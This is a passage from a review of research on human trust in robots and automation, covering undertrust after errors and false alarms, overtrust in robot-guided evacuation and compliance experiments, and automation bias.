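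Fear of technology may matter as much as willingness to trust. *Between Fear and Trust* (Zafrani, 2022) surveyed 384 people about Gymmy, a robot that leads older adults through exercises and memory games. Fear was considerably more strongly related than trust to how people rated the robot. Zafrani then studied 19 older adults who used Gymmy in daily life. Those who disliked the robot and were disappointed had expressed fear of technology before the study began, while those who enjoyed it and came to trust it had reported none. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a questionnaire on trust alone can miss a reason why people reject a robot.

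Culture is harder to assess. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) lists it among the human factors, along with gender, nationality, emotions and self-confidence. But trust questionnaires do not work the same way across nationalities, so a gap between two countries' average scores may partly reflect the questionnaire.

Expertise belongs to the situation because it depends on the task. A cardiologist is an expert on heart scans but may be a novice with skin lesions. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports that knowledge of the field and technical understanding generally go with more trust, but that trust can rise and then fall as experience grows. In the flood-defense experiment, however, people who rated their own AI literacy highly trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more. These ratings may partly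 measure confidence, and people who feel able to spot bad advice may be more willing to use a source they doubt.

A heavy workload may also lower people's trust in a robot while increasing their reliance on it. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* suggests that complex, demanding environments may lower trust because people under stress struggle to monitor or understand what a robot is doing. But they also have less time to do the work themselves or check the robot, so they may rely on it more.

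*Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* reports that people trust AI more for low-stakes jobs such as sorting data than in healthcare, criminal justice or autonomous transportation. But these uses differ in the kind of work as well as the stakes. People may doubt that software can judge a patient's illness, whatever the consequences of a mistake. To separate the two, an experiment would have to keep the task the same and change only how serious an error would be.

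Learned trust starts to form before a person has used the machine. It keeps changing during use, and it usually falls further after a bad experience than it rises after an equally good one, according to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*.

### Reputation and appearance

Hancock and colleagues mention military robots that never left their boxes, often because they had a bad reputation or looked too complicated to operate. In such cases, the robot's performance cannot affect trust.

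A short description of an artificial partner can affect how much people trust it. In a 2018 experiment, Feyza Merve Hafızoğlu and Sandip Sen told 100 participants in a trust game that their artificial partner had a reputation for being either fair or unfair. McKenna and colleagues calculated that the good reputation raised trust by 0.50 standard deviations, so the average person who heard it trusted the partner more than about 69 percent of those who heard the bad one. In a second experiment, with 200 people, a good past experience with the partner raised trust by 0.32 standard deviations compared with a bad one. The samples are too small to show that reputation matters more than experience. The reputation was also for fairness, so the result may not carry over to claims about a machine's skill.

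A body can also raise trust. McKenna and colleagues include an experiment in which 65 people trusted a small robot 0.63 standard deviations more than a tablet. It is less clear whether the body should look human. Another study they include, with only 42 participants, found almost no difference in trust between a human-like avatar and a robot. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that the factors influencing trust, such as human likeness, can both help and hinder it.

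One proposed explanation is the *uncanny valley*. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, until the robots look almost but not quite human and become unsettling. The idea remains disputed. An experiment that compares only two robots cannot show this dip in comfort, and robots that differ in human likeness usually differ in other ways, such as size or how smoothly they move. Even where the dip exists, it may affect comfort more than trust, since someone could find a robot's face eerie and still expect it to deliver the right medicine.

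Human likeness may also affect different kinds of trust differently. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* separates trust in a robot's performance from acceptance of it as a trusted social agent. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) made a similar distinction across 20 studies and found tentative evidence that human-like features lower children's trust in a robot's competence. A friendly face might make a child more willing to confide in a robot without giving the child a reason to think it can do sums.

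### Warmth in conversational AI

*Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* reports that people trust robots more when they seem competent and warm, where warmth includes compatible intentions as well as social behavior. Even without a face, a chatbot can seem warm or cold through its wording. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, a 2026 study, found that people trust AI agents less when they seem less warm.

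Making a chatbot's answers friendlier does not necessarily have the same effect. The experiment on the flood-defense budget also varied the assistant's tone. The warm version greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis, while the neutral version gave the same arguments plainly. Participants noticed the difference, but it did not detectably change their trust or their decisions. Among those who had first approved the experts' budget, 54 to 60 percent rejected it after talking to either version of the assistant.

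Warmth alone even made the assistant less persuasive. On average, people's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. This disadvantage disappeared when the assistant also tailored its explanations to the person's work or hobbies.

The neutral assistant already scored 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the emojis may have had little room to raise the score. The participants also had nothing personal at stake in a fictional city's budget. People may also judge warmth partly by what they think an agent intends, and praise and emojis are weak evidence of that. An assistant that asked what the user wanted, or admitted that its advice might not suit them, would be a better test.

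### Matching appearance to ability

When a robot looks more capable than it is, people expect too much of it. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that people form these expectations before the first interaction, because they quickly infer a robot's abilities and personality from its looks and manner. Decades of fiction have taught them to read large eyes and soft features as kindness and an armored humanoid body as competence. Makers of home robots raise these expectations further with expressive faces, plush surfaces and selected demonstration videos.

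Soft robots can seem safer than they are. Their flexible bodies look gentle, and in one caregiving study a single brief interaction with a soft gripper raised trust in robots. But softness does not guarantee that a robot will limit the force it applies or recover safely from a fault. A robot can also look less capable than it is. People then avoid it and never discover what it can do, so their expectations stay low. Pagliarani and colleagues consider overestimating a robot more dangerous than underestimating it, because overestimation can lead to physical contact that a person did not expect, whereas underestimation leaves a useful machine unused.

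The correlation between trust and a robot's attributes rose from 0.03 in the 2011 meta-analysis to a reported 0.45 in its update, but the correlation between trust and performance also rose, to 0.60. The update also counts transparency and predictability as attributes, along with looks. The claim that meta-analyses show trust increasingly depends on a robot's form and personality rather than its measured performance therefore goes too far.

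Their main recommendation, which does not depend on that claim, is that a robot's appearance, manner and social cues should fit its role and real abilities, even if this makes it less appealing. They note that low initial expectations lead to less disappointment than overselling does. They also propose structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before using it alone, and standard signals, similar to traffic signals, that would indicate capabilities and limitations across brands.

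To check whether people judge a robot's abilities accurately, designers would ask them to estimate, for example, its success rate or contact force, and compare their answers with measurements. If users think a robot grasps objects successfully 90 percent of the time and tests show 60 percent, they overestimate its success rate by 30 percentage points. For a robot that hands cups of water to hospital patients, designers would compare the contact force each patient expects with the force the arm produces, and record whether the patient pulls away. They would need to report overestimates and underestimates separately, because the two could cancel out in an average.

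These measures would make the expectation gap visible, but nobody has yet shown that the full set of recommendations improves reliance. Companies may also have little reason to adopt them, since a robot that looks more capable than it is may sell better.

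## How errors and false alarms lead to undertrust

People lose trust in a machine when they see it fail, and regain some of it when the machine works again. Researchers first followed these changes closely in a simulated milk pasteurization plant. Operators had to heat raw milk to 70–85 degrees Celsius. Cooler milk had to be reheated, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Operators could run equipment by hand or switch it to automatic control, so researchers could compare what people said about the automation with how much they used it.

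### The pasteurization experiments

In a 1992 experiment, John Lee and Neville Moray had operators run the plant for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. Operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. The researchers introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

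*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) found that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) found that trust could begin to recover even while a fault continued, though not to its earlier level. Operators may have learned what the fault did and how to work around it.

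In 1996, Muir and Moray varied how accurately a plant's pump followed its setting and how accurately its display reported what the pump was doing. Trust was highest when there was no error, lower when the error was constant, and lowest when it varied. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to an independent component.

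Whether one component's errors affect trust in the others may depend on the system's design. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 people use a simulated smart home with four components. All four worked perfectly at first, and then the reliability of one dropped to 60 percent. When a single voice assistant spoke for the whole system, people's trust in every component changed, but when each component had its own assistant, trust fell only for the faulty one.

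Muir and Moray's results come from six male engineering students, and later attempts to repeat them have had mixed success. Jieun Lee ran the task with 12 male students, then with 12 students who were half women and mostly from engineering. In both groups, only errors in the display significantly lowered overall trust. The original students used automatic pump control 11.67 percent of the time, while Lee's two groups used it 63.87 and 26.86 percent of the time. Muir and Moray reported a strong positive correlation between trust and use of the automation, but in Lee's second group the correlation was only 0.09.

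Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also found a different basis for trust. Muir and Moray's students seemed to start from faith that the machine would cope with future situations, while trust in the replication depended more on whether people thought they could count on the machine to do its job. The finding that faults lower trust is better supported than any of these details, because researchers have since repeated it with very different machines.

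### Why a failure costs more than a success earns

Yang and colleagues measured how trust rose and fell after each trial. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then 40 pairs that each contained one picture from the series. For each pair, participants chose the picture they thought they had seen, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

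| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

When the person's own answers were the same, wrong advice lowered trust 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as correct advice raised it. It therefore took about three correct recommendations to make up for one wrong one.

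The consequences of an error also affected how much trust people lost. Participants who started with the right answer lost more trust in the aid if they followed its wrong advice (5.0 points) than if they ignored it (3.7 points). Correct advice raised trust more among people who had been wrong (1.9 points) than among those who had been right (1.2 points). Skilled people may therefore be slow to trust a good machine, because its correct advice mostly confirms what they already know.

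Some of the gap between losses and gains in trust is reasonable. Suppose a person's running estimate of a machine's success rate is 90 percent. A success differs from that estimate by 10 points and a failure by 90, so a failure should move the estimate nine times as far. At 70 percent, a failure should move it only about 2.3 times as far. But Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on the size of the changes, so trust probably depended on more than this kind of estimate. However, with only 75 people across three levels of reliability, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

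Another explanation is that bad events generally affect people's attitudes more than equally good ones. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites psychological research supporting this and gives a loss-to-gain ratio of about 1.5, which it credits to Hancock and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis. That ratio needs caution because the paper describes the meta-analysis as covering 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The correlations it takes from the meta-analysis also can't show how much trust changes after a single success or failure. Yang and colleagues' figures are a better guide because they come from ratings after every trial.

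Trust can hold steady or rise over time even if one failure lowers it much more than one success raises it, because successes may be much more common. If one failure cancels out three successes, trust should fall over time only when a machine fails more than one time in four. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, trust after the last trial averaged 57 points for the aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for the 80 percent aid and 82 for the 90 percent aid.

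The loss of trust also depends on the kind of failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in it to get a score from −5 to 5.

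Seeing the robot succeed raised the score by 1.31 points on average. Seeing it push the bottle instead of gripping it lowered the score by 3.40, and seeing it freeze lowered it by 2.46. The score fell by only 0.67 when the robot threw away a stapler instead of the bottle, and barely changed when it threw away a reusable thermos. Some participants seem to have given the robot credit for moving well, and 42 percent of those who saw the thermos video thought the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the types of failure affected the score differently is weak after correction for multiple tests.

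People quickly regained trust in the robot. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95 percent of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Those who had first seen an uncorrected failure still scored lower, at 3.88 against 4.58. They had also seen one fewer success than everyone else, so the failure may not account for the whole gap.

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) reports a similar recovery in trust after a more severe failure. Thirty-two people wore a headset and worked with a virtual robot arm to unscrew the covers of five car batteries. The robot handled every screw in one run, but in the other it failed on rusty screws and finally hit a battery, which exploded. People who saw the bad run first still rated their trust at 5.88 out of 7 after the good run, compared with 6.12 for people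 who had the good run first. The difference was not significant, but each group had only 16 people, and some may have treated the second run as a fresh start.

### When the failure happens

A questionnaire at the end of a session can miss a loss of trust after a failure if trust has since recovered. Munjal Desai and colleagues studied this with people operating a robot remotely. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes one of their set-ups. Operators could drive the robot by hand or put it in a semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and the researchers changed its reliability. The researchers measured trust by the time operators spent in each mode, although strictly this measures reliance.

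In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made the robot unreliable at different points in different runs. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) asked people about their trust during the run. Early drops in reliability lowered trust, but ratings taken after the run did not show the loss. Trust also showed inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's reliability.

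Suppose an operator's trust falls from 7 to 4 when the robot fails in the second minute, then climbs back to 6 by the tenth. A questionnaire at the end records a loss of one point. If the same failure comes in the ninth minute, the questionnaire records most of the three-point loss. The late failure looks more damaging because the operator's trust has had less time to recover.

It is hard to say whether early or late failures reduce trust more. Violette and colleagues describe the bias toward recent events as well documented in research on robots, but Alessandra Rossi and colleagues found that severe errors at the start of an interaction also significantly damaged trust. To separate the effects of timing and recovery, researchers need to measure trust throughout the interaction and let people see the same number of successes after each failure.

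### Trust compared with self-confidence

Desai's 2012 study also found that people's trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. A person who loses trust in a machine has to do the job some other way, so the decision to take over also depends on how much they trust themselves. In 1994, Lee and Moray proposed that operators use automation when they trust it more than their own skill, and take over when their self-confidence is higher.

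The rule can lead to disuse or misuse even when users' trust in the machine matches its accuracy, because they may misjudge their own skill. Suppose a machine gets 80 percent of cases right and its users know this. A user who gets 70 percent right but believes the figure is 90 will take over and do worse than the machine, which is disuse. A user who gets 90 percent right but believes the figure is 70 will leave the machine in control, which is misuse. Recent errors by the machine can also cause disuse by lowering a user's trust in it below their self-confidence, even if they judge their own skill correctly.

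The main support for the rule comes from John Lee's thesis. In a simulated pasteurization plant, a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases toward manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. These high figures reflect all three factors, not only trust and self-confidence.

Operators also seem to give up on automation more readily than on themselves. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Perhaps they blamed the disturbance rather than their own skill, so their self-confidence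 did not fall as much as it should have.

Jieun Lee's second replication gives the rule weaker support. When students rated their trust higher than their self-confidence, they used automatic pump control 31 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when their self-confidence was higher. The difference is in the direction the rule predicts, but a strict version of the rule would predict a far larger one. Trust and self-confidence also rose together as students learned to run the plant (correlation of about 0.6). Experience with a machine can therefore increase people's trust in it without changing how much they use it.

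Undertrust can take people's attention away from other work even when they keep using the machine. John Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, and Muir and Moray found the same relationship. The extra checking is sensible if the machine is unreliable, but otherwise it is a distraction.

### False alarms and misses

An alarm can lose people's trust even if it works exactly as designed. Suppose a dangerous event occurs in 1 percent of cases. An alarm detects 90 percent of these events, but it also sounds in 5 percent of the cases where nothing is wrong. In 10,000 cases, this gives:

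| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| **No alarm** | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are true. Because the event is rare, even a small error rate across the many safe cases produces more false alarms than true ones. If the event occurred in 10 percent of cases, 67 percent of alarms from the same system would be true.

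Better detection would hardly help, because even if the alarm caught every event, only 17 percent of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent instead would raise the share of correct alerts to 48 percent.

With 5.5 false alarms for every true one, responding to all of them is worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a true alarm is more than 5.5 times the harm of acting on a false one. A wind-shear alert like the one before the crash of Flight 1016 could easily meet that standard. A warning about a minor fault might not if responding stops a production line for an hour, and a worker who ignores it may understand the odds well. Ignoring most alarms is also reasonable when people can quickly check them and respond only to the ones that look real.

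People often respond to some alarms and ignore others. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that most participants responded to about the same proportion of alarms as were true. With the alarm in the table, someone who did this at random would respond to about 14 of the 90 true alarms and 76 of the 495 false ones. Unless they can tell true alarms from false ones, they would do better to respond to all of them or none, depending on the stakes.

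After false alarms, people respond more slowly or less often when an alarm sounds, whereas after misses they stop assuming that silence means safety and spend more time checking the situation themselves. Researchers following Joachim Meyer use *compliance* for acting on an alarm and *reliance* for carrying on while it is silent, which is narrower than the general meaning of *reliance*.

The effects of misses and false alarms overlap. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students tracked a target while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. Misses mainly made students less willing to assume all was well when the aid was silent. False alarms did this too, but they also made students respond less to alarms and hurt overall performance more than misses did. One likely reason is that everyone notices a false alarm but may not notice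 a miss.

Designers often set an alarm to sound at slight signs of danger because a missed event can be disastrous. The alarm then detects more events, but if people stop responding to it, fewer of its warnings lead to action.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people forecast outcomes such as how well business school students would perform. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

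This is a clear case of undertrust. Dropping an algorithm after an error makes sense only if the alternative is better, and participants switched to a less accurate forecaster.

But people do not generally dislike advice from algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people moved their estimates further toward identical advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they chose between the algorithm and their own judgment. National security experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

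These findings are fairly consistent. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had. Many people may therefore start with high expectations of an algorithm and lose trust when it falls short. The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was people's own judgment, which also fits Lee and Moray's rule about self-confidence.

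A loss of trust may affect the use of machines more than the use of human help. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared automation with human partners in a simulated industrial process. In both cases, people gave fewer tasks to a partner they trusted less, but the link was weaker when the partner was human.

However, seeing errors does not always lead to aversion. Most of Violette and colleagues' participants bet on the robot again after it succeeded, and most of the students in Jones, Wong and colleagues' 2026 experiment adopted an AI assistant's answer after it had misled them four times. Algorithm aversion occurs in some choices between a person and a machine, but it can't be used to predict how people will respond to every faulty system.

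### The SWORD robot

The military robot SWORD is a common example of disuse in robotics. Soldiers in Iraq left it unused after malfunctions made it move unexpectedly. Hancock and colleagues, citing a 2010 paper by Ogreten, Lackey and Nicholson, say that the soldiers did not trust it to work safely in dangerous situations.

The case shows how a few failures can outweigh everything a machine can do, but it is less clear that the soldiers trusted SWORD too little. An unexpected movement by a combat robot could kill someone on its own side, so even a rare malfunction might do more expected harm than the robot's successes did good. We can't call this undertrust without knowing how often SWORD malfunctioned and how much it could have helped, and Hancock and colleagues give neither figure. The soldiers may have been appropriately cautious by the definitions used for other machines.

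Participants in the laboratory experiments regained their trust by seeing a system succeed. Soldiers who never used SWORD in the field had no chance to see it succeed, even if it deserved more trust.

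## Why people follow robots and vehicles that are wrong

Soldiers left SWORD unused after it malfunctioned. In a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, by contrast, people followed a robot that some of them had seen go wrong minutes earlier. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes the experiment, which has become the standard example of overtrust in robotics.

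### The staged fire

For *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Georgia Tech researchers asked volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. Some volunteers watched it enter the wrong room and circle twice before it found the right one.

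While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly.

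The figure of 26 out of 26 leaves out four of the 30 people who began the study. Two were excluded for unrelated reasons, and two stayed in the conference room (Ubergizmo, 2016). If the two who stayed count as not following the robot, the rate is 26 of 28, or 93 percent. Only 13 people had seen the robot make mistakes. All 13 followed it, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75 percent, so the mistakes could have deterred a sizable minority of people without the experiment showing it.

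It is also debatable whether following the robot was an error. The robot pointed to a real exit, and a guide robot might have information that the usual way out was blocked.

Smaller follow-up tests are stronger evidence of overtrust. Computerworld's *People trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* reports that five people saw the robot stop and heard a researcher say it had broken down, yet still followed it in the emergency. In another test, with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, which nobody had a good reason to think was an exit. Two followed its directions, two stood beside it instead of leaving, and two left the way they had come in.

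But some people stopped following the robot at the dark room. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016) quotes the researchers as saying that errors during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that stopped people from following the robot.

### Testing the explanations

The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Time pressure alone does not explain the result, because errors mattered a great deal in the researchers' earlier simulation, which also put people under time pressure.

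In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people tried to find their way out of a virtual office building twice, choosing before each attempt whether to use a guide robot. In the emergency version, 129 people had 60 seconds to get out and "survive". Among those who used the robot on the first attempt, 29 of 30 chose it again if it had led them straight to the exit, but only 31 of 60 chose it again if it had wandered or stopped in the wrong place.

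A second version offered 106 people a bonus of up to $1 for a quick exit. Bad guidance again cut the share who said they trusted the robot by about half. But 42 of the 60 people who got bad guidance used the robot again, compared with 25 of 30 after good guidance, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants said they were curious, or that a poor guide was better than none. So people may follow a robot they don't trust, like the students who used AI they distrusted.

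The kind of error the robot made probably helps explain the contrast with the staged fire. In the simulation, the robot failed to find an exit, and participants then decided whether to let it find another. In the building, it failed to find a conference room, and people may have thought this revealed little about how it would perform in an emergency. In the dark room, an error in the emergency task did make people less likely to follow the robot, which fits this explanation. Participants in the simulation also had to make an explicit choice, while in the building the robot was already there, pointing.

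The evidence on authority is mixed. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, note that several people in the staged fire mentioned the robot's illuminated sign when asked why they had followed it. But Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which 32 people trusted a humanoid robot more when researchers presented it as an assistant to a human authority than when it was in charge. That experiment did not involve an emergency, in which people may be more willing to take orders.

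The volunteers may instead have trusted the experimenters. They knew they were in a university study, and a university is unlikely to send its students into a fire. The researchers suggested that people may have sensed no real danger, been acting out of politeness, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, and any of these would make following it reasonable.

The two simulations hint that perceived danger affects whether people choose to follow a robot. About 85 percent of participants chose the robot at first when they stood to lose a bonus, but only 70 percent did when their simulated survival was at stake, and many said they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. The simulations also used different robots and instructions, so the stakes may not explain the whole difference. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction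 Research* (2021), warns that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will show how people react in a real emergency.

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer virtual-reality experiment designed to rule out the possibility that participants follow a robot because they feel obliged to. The robot first encourages people to explore a building on their own and tells them they may leave by any exit. In a second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. The robot then advises hiding, and later tries to lead the participant past nearby exits toward the gunman. For one group it shuts down instead, which shows what people do without its advice. The paper presents the method but does not report how many people followed the robot.

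*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, by Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), is the closest thing to a replication of the staged fire. The researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit. They reported that 95.28 percent followed, which matches 101 of 106 people, so the calculation probably left some out. The figure combines all the experimental conditions, so it supports the finding that people follow robots in an alarm, but not the finding that a robot's earlier errors make no difference.

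Alan Wagner worked on both studies. When he reviewed the field in 2021, he knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his own group's research. In that experiment, the robot influenced about 12 percent of evacuees. The rate of following depends on the set-up, and independent teams still need to repeat the Georgia Tech experiment, but it has already influenced design. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason why robots should keep out of people's way in an evacuation instead of guiding them.

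### Letting a robot into a locked building

People also comply with robots when there is no emergency. Booth and colleagues placed a wheeled robot outside locked dormitories at Harvard University and had it ask passersby to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to admit strangers, and less than a week before the study, an email had warned students about thieves who followed people inside. The study covered 108 people in 72 trials.

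| Request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot carrying cookies asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The cookies made the robot look like a delivery machine from an invented company called Robot Grub. Many people who met the robot without cookies said they could not tell what it was for, but nobody said this when it carried them. An apparent purpose was enough for people to let it in, although anyone can put cookies on a robot.

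In 15 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these they let it through anyway. This finding is weaker than it looks, partly because many of the comments came from interviews afterwards. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. People are more likely to mention a bomb in answer to the first question. The link between mentioning a bomb and helping was also not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

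Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, but some people may have thought it rude to shut a door on the robot, and one admitted she let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. People who trusted autonomous systems more were more likely to help (correlation of 0.38), so trust seems to have been part of the reason. People may also be no more careless with robots than with other people. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

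### Odd requests from a faulty home robot

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues had forty people meet a home-companion robot in a house. The robot either worked properly or made errors, then asked them to do unusual things, such as throw away someone's private letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. People who saw the errors rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but were about as likely as the others to do what it asked.

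The request did matter, as participants were less willing to do things they could not undo. Later papers disagree about whether they complied when doing so exposed private information. Booth and colleagues say that nobody carried out a task that breached digital privacy, but Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots* (2021), say that people complied even when this leaked information. Participants may have assumed that the letters were props and that the researchers would not let them do real damage, so the experiment has the same weakness as the staged fire.

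### Changing a decision to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied a simulated drone strike in which participants had their own evidence. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children but had not told them that the robot's answers were random.

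| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's body made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-size robot and its image on a screen had the same influence. Online, people changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of cases when a humanoid robot disagreed and in 65.1 percent when a machine that answered in a text box did. People who thought the robot more intelligent changed their minds more often, which suggests they believed it was competent and were not only being obedient.

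Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The advice was worthless, so trusting it was overtrust by the definition used for other machines. But participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was worthless, because they never learned which answers were right, and disagreement in half the trials was not a clear warning. Two competent judges who are each right 72 percent of the time and err independently will disagree in about 40 percent of yes-or-no cases. That is about five trials in 12, compared with six in the study.

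Participants also changed their answers mainly when they were unsure. In the laboratory, their average initial confidence was 49 percent when they changed their answer and 66 percent when they kept it. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the adviser is competent. The danger is that participants assumed the machine was competent, although it had told them it could be wrong and had given them no evidence that it was ever right. Most participants were not soldiers, and the researchers did not design the task to imitate real military targeting.

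### Complacency and automation bias

Human-factors researchers use two terms for people's overreliance on automation. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, brings them together. *Complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than one should, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. *Automation bias* means giving automated advice too much weight, so that people miss contrary evidence or discount it too heavily.

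Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice. The people who followed the robot's directions to the dark room made this error, as does a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alert. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a pilot misses a fire because no alert sounded.

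Parasuraman and Manzey discuss three causes of automation bias. People tend to choose the option that takes the least mental effort, and accepting advice is easier than checking it. They also often think a machine's analysis is better than their own. Holbrook's participants, for example, rated the robot more capable at the task than themselves. Finally, people may share responsibility with a machine as they would with a colleague, and so put in less effort. Experts, including doctors using diagnostic software, show both complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias.

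Reliable machines can be hard to supervise because people see little reason to keep checking a machine that behaves consistently. In a 1993 experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low.

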